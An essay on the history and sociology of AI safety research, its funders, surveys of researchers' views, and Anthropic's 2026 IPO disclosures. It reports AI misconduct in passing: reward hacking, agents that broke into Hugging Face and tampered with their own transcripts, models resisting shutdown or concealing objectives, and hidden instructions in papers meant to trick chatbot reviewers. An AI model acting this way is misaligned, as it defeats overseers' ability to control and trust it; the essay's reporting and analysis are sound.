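*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four co-authors at Google, OpenAI and two universities, hardly mentioned superintelligence. Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, credit it with turning philosophical concerns into a technical research agenda of five problems. The paper illustrated them with a cleaning robot. The robot may knock over a vase because its goal doesn't include keeping vases intact ("negative side effects"), or cover up a mess because it is rewarded for not seeing one ("reward hacking"). Its owner cannot inspect everything it does ("scalable oversight"). It should avoid dangerous experiments as it learns, such as putting a wet mop in an electrical socket ("safe exploration"), and habits it learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory ("distributional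 shift").

Roytburg and Miller connect side effects with Bostrom's paperclips, and scalable oversight with the difficulty of supervising a superintelligence. A graduate student did not need to know either connection to work on these problems. Reward hacking, for example, happens in systems that people can build and test, so a student could run an experiment, publish it at an ordinary conference and be judged by the field's usual standards. This largely removed the difficulty of arguing about a machine that did not exist. However, a researcher may study reward hacking only because it spoils products, so the growing number of papers on these problems does not show that the researchers fear extinction.

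In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a much blunter statement. Its single sentence, quoted in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranks that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared computer science's highest prize for their work on neural networks, signed it, as did the heads of several AI companies, who had interests of their own. Because the statement named extinction, nobody could sign it out of concern about self-driving cars alone. But it gave no mechanism, probability or date, so a scientist who feared an engineered virus could sign it alongside one who feared a self-improving machine.

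A year later, Bengio, Hinton and 23 co-authors set out more of the argument in *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress*, published in the peer-reviewed journal *Science*.

### What researchers believe and what persuades them

Surveys are better evidence of what a profession thinks than lists of famous signatories. The largest survey of AI experts, by the research group AI Impacts, covered thousands of researchers who had published conference papers. According to Field, roughly 40% of them put the chance of catastrophic outcomes above 10%.

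To find out why experts disagree, Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and got 111 responses. He asked how well they knew eight technical terms, four from machine learning and four from AI safety, and how far they agreed with nine statements. He based the statements on the most common objections in 42 earlier interviews, which he extracted with a language model. For five of the statements, the table shows the share of respondents who agreed and each group's average on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

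| Statement | Agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
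| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

The first line is Field's headline result, which he rounds to 78% in the abstract. It is a weak form of agreement. Since 77% and 43% add up to 120%, at least a fifth of the sample must have agreed both that researchers should be concerned and that the risks are overstated. Those views are consistent, but together they express less concern than the 2023 statement.

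The answers fell into two clusters. Some respondents saw AI as a controllable tool that people can switch off and that has no drives of its own. Others expected it to become an uncontrollable agent. Karnofsky and the Singularity Institute had a similar disagreement in 2012. People in the first cluster wanted AGI sooner and knew fewer of the safety terms. For example, 41% of those less familiar with "scalable oversight" thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 15% of those who knew the term.

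Field's survey can't establish his suggestion that scepticism may stem more from unfamiliarity with the safety literature than from disagreement with it. Researchers who are already worried have a reason to learn the vocabulary, so the worry may come first. The sample also included about ten safety researchers, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey, who were the most worried and the most familiar with safety terms. Even a few such people can strengthen a correlation in a group of 111. The correlations were still modest. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the view that the risks are overstated, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in the answers.

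A vocabulary test is also an odd measure of understanding, because some respondents may have understood the problem without knowing one community's terms for it. For example, 77% knew at most the name of "coherent extrapolated volition", a term Yudkowsky coined in 2004. Most knew little or nothing about "instrumental convergence" either, yet 51% agreed that advanced AIs would develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is much of what the term means. (Field writes in the abstract that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but in his results 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well, and at least 37% knew a little about it.)

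The survey included an experiment that could in principle have shown a cause. Field randomly gave each respondent one of four short readings: a piece by Russell, Bill Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, or a WIRED article that did not mention AGI or extinction. Afterwards respondents were slightly more concerned, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the four readings had similar effects. Field takes this as a sign that the two worldviews are resistant to change. A simpler explanation is that only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 for each text, which is too few to detect anything but a large effect. Respondents found Russell's piece the most convincing. One objected that a reading about rapid scaling was too much like Kurzweil, who had extrapolated progress in chips until they matched the brain.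 That respondent, at least, still had the confusion that had troubled the Singularity Institute.

In an earlier test, in 2022, Vael Gates and Collin Burns gave 28 machine-learning researchers introductory texts on AI safety and asked how much they liked, agreed with and learned from each one. These readers also preferred technical pieces for a machine-learning audience, generally by machine-learning researchers, to philosophical ones. They liked Jacob Steinhardt's essays on how larger models behave in unexpected ways, and liked Joseph Carlsmith's long report on power-seeking AI less. Marius Hobbhahn, then a doctoral student in machine learning, also recommended a technical approach that year after talking to more than 100 academics. They had been fairly open to AI safety when he avoided alarmism and discussed technical details, but they had little career incentive to switch to it.

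These studies are small, old and informal, and readers can like a text without changing their minds. But their results are consistent with the larger history, in which the worry spread furthest among researchers after other researchers restated it in the field's own terms.

### Forums and peer review

David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics considered people who worked on existential risk "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard, compared the suspicion to how you feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion".

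Where safety research appears has affected its standing among scientists. Many safety researchers publish first, or only, on LessWrong or its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. Newcomers to the Forum have to win the trust of existing members, usually by writing good posts on LessWrong, and a job in the field is not enough. LessWrong also carries posts about transhumanism and other subjects that outsiders may find strange. Krueger collected the reasons that safety researchers outside universities give for avoiding academic venues. They say that everybody they want to talk to already works with them, that they don't know how to write machine-learning papers, and that they are too busy. The first reason is the most worrying, because it rules out criticism from anyone they have not already chosen to work with.

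In a 2023 study of the field's culture, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues examined its forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They argued that these activities reinforce one another and bind several overlapping groups into one "epistemic community" with its own values and ways of producing knowledge. A student may join a club, read *Superintelligence*, use the community's career advice to find a job at an AI company, and then keep up with research on the same forums. In *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues cite this work among criticisms that the field's ties to effective altruism and rationalism have made its opinions too uniform and shut out other voices.

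These close ties don't make the community's claims false. Physicists also train their own students, and academics often marry one another. The ties in AI safety are closer, because donors, researchers and company staff often share a few buildings in London and the San Francisco Bay Area. Transformer, which made this criticism at length, itself gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, which funds much of the field.

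Isolation also wastes effort. University researchers who study language models complain that newcomers to "mechanistic interpretability", which tries to work out what the parts of a neural network compute, keep rediscovering existing methods. A reviewer from the older field would probably have recognised those methods.

Safety researchers answer that journals are too slow. Hobbhahn, who now runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, by which time newer models are out. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center described someone who expects AGI within two years and doesn't want to spend that time writing. Machine learning researchers outside safety mostly agree that publication is slow. They too post papers online before review and often learn of important results on Twitter.

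Peer review in computer science also works badly. The papers are dense, reviewing them is unpaid, and some overworked reviewers hand the job to ChatGPT. The International Conference on Machine Learning has condemned the practice and forbidden authors from hiding instructions in their papers that would trick a chatbot into writing a favourable review. A thoughtful comment thread on LessWrong may well be better than this kind of peer review.

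These replies justify publishing safety research without waiting for a journal, but outsiders should still be able to check the work, which can happen after publication and need not take long. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers and found no independent replication, outside audit or external attempt to break the result for any of them. Nine discussed their own limitations seriously. Navaie coded all the papers himself, and the sample is so small that the true share with independent checks could be as high as about 28%. He did not code ordinary machine-learning papers for comparison, so his pilot does not show that alignment research is worse than other machine-learning research. He argues that it needs to be better, because a benchmark score of 99.9% is excellent for most purposes but a safety researcher has to worry about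 the remaining 0.1%.

The complaint about forums also applies less to the field as a whole than it once did. Roytburg and Miller found 2,874 papers purely about safety at twelve major conferences between 2020 and 2025. According to Saphra, the subject is now so popular with computer science students that departments have no trouble finding interested students.

### Safety and ethics

Roytburg and Miller counted those papers to measure a different separation, the one between AI safety and AI ethics. Researchers in AI ethics study the harm that existing systems do, such as discrimination, and ask who is accountable for it. Many of them object that speculation about extinction draws money, talent and attention away from people whom AI already hurts. Some safety researchers reply that calls for justice are too vague for an engineer to implement.

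Roytburg and Miller used keywords and then a language model to pick out 6,442 papers about safety or ethics from 102,329 conference papers. They then mapped who had written papers with whom, rather than who had cited whom, because they considered citations a noisier sign of real engagement. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp, either safety or ethics. Just 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the camps. When the researchers removed the 400 best-connected authors, the share of collaborations within one camp rose to 90.7%.

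The division is real, but its size is hard to judge. Roytburg and Miller compared their network with randomly shuffled versions of it. Authors in any two specialities work on different problems, so they will collaborate within their own speciality more often than chance predicts. A comparison with two other neighbouring fields would better test for hostility or neglect. Among authors with at least two papers, 51% had used the vocabulary of both camps. The count excludes work that appeared only on forums or as preprints, where the most isolated safety researchers publish.

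Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 people in safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them. They found that those with technical specialities collaborated less across disciplines and placed less value on research with human subjects. They recruited mainly through a conference meant to bring the two fields together, so their respondents were probably friendlier to the other field than most researchers are.

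Part of the dispute is over which research counts as AI "safety". *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) considers a simple definition that includes any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI. A study of a biased hiring program would then count. The paper points out that people in the field often talk as if the field's purpose were to prevent catastrophes from future systems, which would exclude that study. Accepting the simple definition would give the field many more allies and more evidence of harm, but it would also make it harder to say what was distinctive about the original worry. *Concrete Problems* created the same difficulty when it made the worry respectable.

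### The comparison with ape-language research

Scientists who take the risks seriously made a more specific criticism. In 2025 Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute compared research on "scheming", in which an AI secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Researchers taught chimpanzees hand signs and reported striking moments, such as Washoe signing "water" and "bird" when she saw a swan. Herbert Terrace tried to repeat the success with a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky, but concluded from video recordings that Nim was largely copying his teachers and had not learned to make sentences.

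Summerfield and his colleagues thought research on scheming had some of the same faults. It relied too much on striking anecdotes, often lacked control conditions or a clear theory, and described outputs in words like "wants" and "pretends" that imply a mind. They also thought concerned researchers were prone to over-interpret what they saw. Transformer quotes their warning that most of the papers came from overlapping authors in a "tight-knit community" that already expected superintelligence soon.

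The comparison supports the critics of insularity but gives little support to peer review, which did not catch the problem when the Washoe results appeared in *Science* in 1969. Terrace found it by reviewing his recordings and watching what the teachers did. Safety researchers can make similar checks quickly and without a journal if they release full transcripts, rerun the test without the suspicious instructions, and invite someone who expects a different result to repeat it.

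Some evidence has also come from outside contrived tests. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on cybersecurity evaluations coordinated over a makeshift message board, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. Critics of the ape researchers could say that little had happened beyond the observers' own interpretation. The break-in can't be dismissed that way, though people can still argue over whether "scheming" is the right word for what the agents did.

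### The September 2026 paper

The account of that incident comes from Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*. The 22 authors include Hinton, Bengio, the reinforcement-learning pioneer Andrew Barto, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. Horvitz, who had commissioned the AAAI panel, and Sheila McIlraith, who sat on it, are also authors. Pachocki, Clark and Horvitz signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026). Olson (2026) reported on the paper on 28 September, in *“Window for action may close” if AI begins improving itself*.

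I. J. Good wrote that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues claim only that one is possible and that governments should prepare. They define it as an acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less, and focus on the kind that software alone could cause.

Their argument depends heavily on a quantity they call *r*, the returns to research effort. If AI did all AI research, each improvement in software would let the same computers do more research, but the next improvement would also be harder to find. If *r* is less than 1, the growing difficulty outweighs the added research and progress fades. If it is exactly 1, progress continues at the same rate, and if it is greater than 1, progress speeds up for as long as *r* stays there. A study of historical data from three areas of AI research estimated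 *r* at between about 1.2 and 1.9. At those values, if nothing else slowed it, AI would be progressing ten times faster within about a year and a half.

Other things may well get in the way of a software explosion. Researchers need computers to test their ideas, and the limited data suggest that an explosion could not happen if those tests had to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, though nobody knows whether they do. A training run can also take three months or more, some tasks may be hard to automate, and useful data may run short. Chan and colleagues admit that the evidence is mixed and that the productivity gains from automated research have not yet reached the level an explosion would need, but they think the gap is closing. They cite, among other evidence, Anthropic's report that the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision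 rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026, though Anthropic has a stake in the answer.

The idea at the centre of the Singularity Institute's views now has endorsements of the kind that Karnofsky could not find in 2012. Even the vocabulary has become respectable. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) credits the term "recursive self-improvement" to a 2001 text by Yudkowsky, as an economist might credit any predecessor. One of the September paper's authors works at Forethought and others come from institutes that grew up around AI safety, so outsiders have not simply replaced the old community.

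A paper with 22 authors also does not show what most scientists think. HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă* pointed out that Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and has put the chance of an AI catastrophe below 1%, took no part. 董, in *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, reported a 3 October post in which Hinton said that the idea is old, but that only recently have many researchers at the frontier come to believe it may happen soon. This matches Selman's explanation of the earlier shift, since in both cases scientists changed their views when the technology advanced. AAAI has also returned to the subject. It published a report on 17 topics in AI research in March 2025, and AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025) lists Horvitz and Russell among the speakers at a follow-up discussion of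 AGI.

### Pinker and Alexander

Among scientists outside AI, the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker is one of the best-known sceptics. In September 2026 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, a prominent writer in the rationalist community, challenged him to a public debate. Pinker declined in an open letter, saying that such debates are a poor way to find the truth. He argued that stories like the paperclip maximiser confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. According to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, he also conceded that he had underestimated how capable language models would become and had not expected AI companies to release products so recklessly. He took bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly constrained AI agents seriously, and wanted careful safety engineering, independent oversight and human control.

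Pinker also objected to treating intelligence as a single quantity that runs from animals through people to an all-knowing machine. In his view, any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander answered that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, whatever the philosophical difficulties, and that nobody has given a good reason why progress should stop just below the human level. He cited research in which a single factor explained about 80% of the variation in AI systems' benchmark scores, much as psychologists find that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. In *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence as a "Magical Potion"*, Hanania had suggested to Pinker that arguments over this finding in people have led some to imagine one scale of intelligence for every species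 and machine.

Alexander has the stronger argument about progress. Pinker doubted in 2022 and 2023 that larger models would overcome simple failures of reasoning, and they did. But a general factor in test scores does not refute Pinker's point about experiments. A very intelligent system may still have to wait for a cell culture to grow, and Chan and colleagues give such delays as one reason even superhuman AI might not greatly speed up technology.

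Alexander made it hard for a sceptic to agree with him. He called Pinker's public writing on the subject "dishonorable" and joked that he had proposed a debate only because California forbids challenges to a duel. Readers who shared his anger about posts on social media may have enjoyed this, but an academic who has just admitted two mistakes has little reason to admit a third to someone who says he wants to watch him squirm.

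Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that disputes about whether AGI will transform society are really philosophical disagreements about the history and future of technological change. This fits Field's clusters and may explain why two people who accept the same facts about GPT-6 can still disagree so widely. It fits Pinker's concession less well, because he changed his mind about language models when he saw what they could do.

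Alexander and Pinker disagree less about practical measures than their tone suggests. Both want better safety work, though Alexander also wants an international agreement to slow AI down. They disagree most about extinction, which Alexander has given a probability of between one in five and one in three. Pinker's long reply of 23 November, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), opens with that estimate and a passage from *AI 2027*, a forecast Alexander co-wrote, in which a superintelligent AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Chan and colleagues mention extinction as the extreme case and ask governments to prepare, but they do not describe how it would happen or estimate its probability.

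## What have investors and businesses wanted from these communities?

Donors, investors and executives have wanted different things from the singularity communities. Donors who share the communities' worry about AI pay people to work on the danger. Investors buy part of a company because they think its technology will sell. Executives pay for forecasts to prepare their firms for what is coming. A one-in-five chance of extinction matters a great deal to these donors, but it is much less obvious how an investor or executive should act on it.

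### Jaan Tallinn defends his support

In May 2011, Holden Karnofsky, who evaluates charities for a living, telephoned Jaan Tallinn, a wealthy supporter of the Singularity Institute and an Estonian programmer who had helped to found Skype. Tallinn justified his support in detail during the call and in the emails they exchanged over the next six weeks. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) edited a transcript of the call and agreed to publish it with the emails. Karnofsky published his critique of the institute a year after the call.

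Karnofsky asked whether the institute had produced any papers or tools that would make AI safer. Tallinn said he knew little about its research. He valued it mainly for pointing out the problem. Nobody else had brought it to his attention, and many AI developers he talked to had not considered it. He also thought the Summit was a useful place to discuss and spread these ideas. He wanted to see tools next, such as "tripwires" that would stay hidden from a powerful AI and shut it down if it behaved strangely. He thought the institute already had enough money for what it was doing.

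Karnofsky then suggested, as he would again in his critique, that the institute test itself by selling something useful, such as translation software. Tallinn replied that he cared about the final result and not about "commercial byproducts". He put the chance of people dying in an AI disaster at a double-digit percentage, and compared himself to someone with a terminal disease, who would not insist that the cure have other uses. But he had no comparable test to suggest. When Karnofsky said he saw few technical credentials, Tallinn answered that he had programmed computers for most of his life and could vouch for the staff's intelligence.

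Dario Amodei, who would co-found the AI company Anthropic ten years later, was also on the call and sided mostly with Karnofsky. He thought the institute's ideas of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI were so vague that they probably wouldn't apply to whatever happened. Tallinn had compared the institute's work to defusing a bomb. Amodei said there might be no bomb, or the steps people associated with defusing it might be the most likely to set it off.

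In the emails, Karnofsky expected that if AGI arrived suddenly, it would be a tool rather than an agent. Tallinn replied that this would make the institute's work useless only if such a tool came first, had no harmful side effects while working out its answers, and never helped anyone build a more dangerous kind of AI. He gave the combination less than a 10% chance because it contained "too many ANDs", and probably less than 1% after weighing other evidence. Having three conditions isn't enough to justify that estimate, so Tallinn must also have doubted the individual conditions. If each had an 80% chance, given the ones before, all three would be met about half the time. For the combined chance to fall below 10%, three equally likely conditions would each need a chance below about 46%.

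Karnofsky said this was not exactly his position, since he thought specialised AI would most likely make the institute's work obsolete first. Tallinn would stop funding the work only if he had good reason to believe it was useless, while Karnofsky would recommend it only if he had good reason to believe it would help. Tallinn's argument is persuasive to someone who already thinks disaster fairly likely and has money to spare, but it did not persuade Karnofsky at the time.

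As a donor, Tallinn set no deadline and expected no product. His own conversations with the staff convinced him of their ability. This arrangement suited a small institute working on a machine that did not exist, but it also let the institute go for years without the outside tests that Karnofsky thought it needed.

### The Summit and DeepMind

Peter Thiel gave the institute money too, but he also thought about the Singularity as an investor. According to Axios' *How to invest in the singularity* (2017), he told the 2007 Summit that the only real choice was to bet on the Singularity succeeding wildly rather than on humanity's doom. Anyone who bet on doom and was right would be unable to collect, so an investor can believe that AI may kill everyone and still ignore that possibility when choosing shares.

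Thiel talked about more than returns. The New Atlantis reported that on a panel at the 2009 Summit with Yudkowsky and the longevity researcher Aubrey de Grey, he said that once he had found out about the Singularity, it was natural to get on board and "save the world". At that point he could fund people who worried about the technology and also invest in it, without anyone having to choose between the two.

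DeepMind co-founders Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg spoke at the Summit in 2010 and, through it, met Thiel at a party at his house. Legg had written his doctoral thesis on superintelligent machines. Hassabis had spent a year preparing for the meeting and knew that Thiel loved chess. According to Business Insider, which drew on a New York Times account, Hassabis remarked that the best players understand the different strengths of the bishop and the knight, although the two pieces have the same nominal value. Thiel agreed to see Hassabis, Legg and their co-founder Mustafa Suleyman the next day, and went on to invest about $2.25 million. This was the first significant investment in DeepMind and one of Thiel's first outside Silicon Valley.

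Hassabis got the meeting with a remark about chess, but that probably would not have been enough with most investors. DeepMind's plan to solve intelligence had confused other venture capitalists, while Thiel had been listening to people talk about thinking machines for several years. The Summit gave the founders access to an investor who already took their subject seriously. Nothing in the story suggests that warnings about AI helped to persuade him.

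Tallinn also invested in DeepMind. He called the post title *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel* "moderately misleading", because his fund had missed the first round, joined the next two and ended up with about 1% of the company. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for a reported £400 million, so 1% would have been worth about £4 million. In 2021 Tallinn led a $124 million round for Anthropic. An investor worried about the technology may get a hearing from its developers this way, but the investment also funds their work.

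### Singularity University's customers

Singularity University, which later bought the Summit, sold forecasts. Its founders, Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, taught that the prices of computing, gene sequencing and other technologies fall exponentially, and that managers who expect linear change will react too late. Executives paid more than $10,000 for a course of about a week. They did not need to believe in an intelligence explosion to find the course useful, since one correct warning about a new competitor might be worth more than the fee. But they would not know for years whether the warning was correct, so their willingness to pay is weak evidence that the forecasts were good.

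The university held its courses at NASA's Ames Research Center in California, and Google was an early sponsor. These associations gave it a credibility it had not yet earned through its own record. A visiting executive could easily mistake the address for a scientific endorsement, although the university was only a tenant and was not accredited as a university. In 2012 it became a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, but it kept running a summer programme in which students designed projects to help very large numbers of people. Google later paid for students to attend that programme for free.

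In February 2018, a Bloomberg Businessweek investigation of the university reported an allegation that a teacher had sexually assaulted a student, a theft of more than $15,000 by an executive, and a former employee's complaint of discrimination. It also reported that the university had dismissed 14 of its roughly 170 employees and suspended the summer programme after Google stopped paying for it.

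The allegations damaged the university's reputation, but it is hard to say how much money they cost it. Google had withdrawn before the investigation appeared, so the publicity did not cause the loss of its grant. The university lost the most idealistic part of its work when that one company ended its support, which shows the risk of relying on a famous sponsor. The Singularity Institute had dropped "Singularity" from its name five years earlier, so it did not share a name with the university when the scandal broke.

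### Safety as a product

Amodei makes a business case for safety. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (December 2025) reported his view that companies want AI models they can easily control and understand, and that the same qualities are necessary to avoid disaster. A bank can accept the first claim and ignore the second, because it wants software that follows instructions and doesn't leak customers' data, whatever it thinks about superintelligence.

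The argument works only if the customer wants the same kind of safety as the developer. Anthropic refused to let the American government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the courts had reached different conclusions about the government's actions, and that Anthropic had warned investors the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases.

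A few investors have gone further and backed companies whose main product is safety. Venture funds such as Juniper Ventures and Halcyon Ventures look for such firms. Goodfire, which sells tools for inspecting the inner workings of AI models, raised $50 million in April 2025, partly from Anthropic. Other companies sell "assurance", meaning tests, audits and monitoring that let buyers trust a system they did not build. These businesses sell products that address some of the communities' long-standing concerns. But their customers mostly pay to prevent ordinary failures, so a profitable assurance company would not prove that anyone had reduced the risk of extinction.

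Insurance could in principle do more, because insurers can reward careful companies with lower premiums and stand to lose their own money if they misjudge them. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, founded in 2025 with $15 million, audits AI agents against a safety standard and then insures them. The German reinsurer Munich Re has covered errors by AI systems since 2018, so CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* goes too far when it states that insurers have never had to write policies for AI-related risks.

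Insurance works best when losses are many, small and separate. Insurers can then estimate next year's claims from past ones, and a bad year for one customer is usually an ordinary year for the rest. For a catastrophe caused by AI, they would have no past claims to work from, and if thousands of businesses used the same model, one fault could harm them all at once. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large insurers, including AIG and WR Berkley, had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from some policies. Anthropic told investors that any single insurer, and possibly the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic incident. So far, insurance is more useful as an argument for making chatbots reliable than as a solution to the problem that troubled Tallinn.

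Shareholders in the United States can also press a company directly by putting a request to a vote at its annual meeting, though the result is usually not binding. At Apple in February 2024, about 37.5% of votes supported a request from the labour federation AFL-CIO for a report on the company's use of AI and its ethical guidelines. That was a large minority for a proposal that management opposed. But the sponsors were concerned with matters such as jobs and discrimination, so the vote is weak evidence of how investors regard superintelligence.

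### What Anthropic told its shareholders

Anthropic made its prospectus public on 26 October 2026, and its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. It was the first leading AI developer to go public on its own, as xAI had come to market in June as part of SpaceX. Anthropic said in the prospectus that without enough safeguards and oversight, advanced AI systems could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", a warning that few companies are likely to have given about their own industry.

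Anthropic's warnings to investors filled 93 of the document's 335 pages, while SpaceX's filled 38 of more than 250, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News. Anthropic said its models might resist being shut down, conceal their objectives or behave in ways resembling blackmail. It relied on those models to write much of its code and to do a growing share of its safety research, which a misaligned model could undermine. New models might also arrive faster than the company could test them.

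None of this proves that Anthropic wanted to frighten anyone. American companies have to disclose business risks before they sell shares, and disclosing a risk helps protect them if it happens and shareholders sue. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that long lists of risks are common. The length of the list is therefore weaker evidence of candour than it may seem, though no rule required Anthropic to mention existential risk in those words.

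Most of the passages describe harm to the world as a risk to the company. Anthropic wrote, for example, that a serious accident at any AI developer could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation that "could adversely affect our business". Such language is normal in a prospectus, but it annoyed some of the people who worry most about AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complained that the company mentioned existential risk briefly, always in the passive voice, and played down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, made a different objection, that the filing gave the public little information about the risks to everyone else.

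Anthropic was vaguer about what it spends on reducing these risks. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, citing a Reuters account of an earlier draft, reported that the company called safety work "resource-intensive" with unclear returns and gave no figure for its cost. Anthropic had separately said that safety work used about 6% of the computing power for its AI research during a sample week in July. An investor could consider that a modest expense, but someone who shared Amodei's estimate of a 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity might find it surprisingly small.

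Investors also had to accept unusual limits on their power. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' interests against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. A separate trust can elect or remove most of the board. ABC News' *What investors should know about Anthropic's unusual IPO* (2026) explained that the seven founders hold a special class of stock with 50.1% of the votes. Together, they can therefore defeat any shareholder proposal, including one for more safety.

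Before the sale, analysts disagreed about whether these arrangements would lower the share price. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that the public purpose might lead some investors to discount the stock. PitchBook (2026), which sells research to investors, treated the mission as another uncertainty in valuing the company. Its analysts gave the company's governance a fairly high score of 8.0 but thought this could fall to 5.5 or rise to 8.5 once the details were public.

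Buyers wanted more shares than Anthropic had planned to sell. Anthropic (2026) announced that 980 million shares would be sold at $83 each, above the expected range of $70 to $78, for a total of $81.3 billion. The founders' own shares made up nearly $2 billion of that. According to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), private sales to Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and others brought the total above $107 billion. The shares closed their first day 17% higher, at $97.17.

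Prospective buyers lowered their valuation of Anthropic twice before its IPO, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). They valued the company at up to $2 trillion in early October, at between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion after Anthropic briefed them on its finances, and at about $1.2 trillion or $1.3 trillion after technology shares fell sharply on 5 November. Revenue and the state of the market seem to have influenced investors. The Paypers did not attribute either change to the warnings about catastrophe.

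These investors need not have examined and rejected the extinction argument to invest, because Thiel's reasoning from 2007 still applies. If AI killed everyone, a person who had bought shares in a supermarket instead of Anthropic would lose just as much, so the possibility gives an investor no reason to prefer the supermarket. Smaller disasters can affect that choice, because a lawsuit or a ban can ruin one company and leave others unharmed. Share prices can reflect those risks, but the market has no way to charge a company for risking the lives of people who own none of its shares.

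The case that safety is good for business has therefore reached people whom Tallinn's argument never could, by offering reliable software and fast-growing revenue. Anthropic's investors don't have to accept Tallinn's estimate of the danger, and they may object if the company one day acts on a similar estimate at their expense.

### The investors who became opponents

Thiel eventually turned against the people he had once funded. In private lectures in San Francisco in 2025, he argued that the Antichrist of the twenty-first century would be someone who wanted to stop science. Newspapers that obtained recordings reported that he named Yudkowsky and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg as examples. He thought a tyrant could win power over the whole world by promising to protect people from catastrophe, and he feared the global government that might enforce a halt to AI more than he feared AI.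 This is an objection to Yudkowsky's remedy more than to his premises, because someone who holds it can still think superintelligence is possible.

Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, also attacked the premises. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), he called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a category error, because AI is code that people build and run and has no wants of its own. Bostrom's paperclip maximiser was meant to answer this objection, since it needs only a goal and the ability to pursue it, not a living creature's desires. A few months later, in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen listed "existential risk" among the ideas he considered hostile to progress and compared deaths that faster AI could have prevented to murder. His firm invests in AI companies and would gain from lighter regulation, though he may also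 sincerely hold these views.

In August 2025 his firm and other technology investors started Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The other large donors included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. The network wanted a single national framework for AI and opposed separate state rules. A rival network, Public First, used money from Anthropic and AI safety advocates to support candidates who favoured stricter rules.

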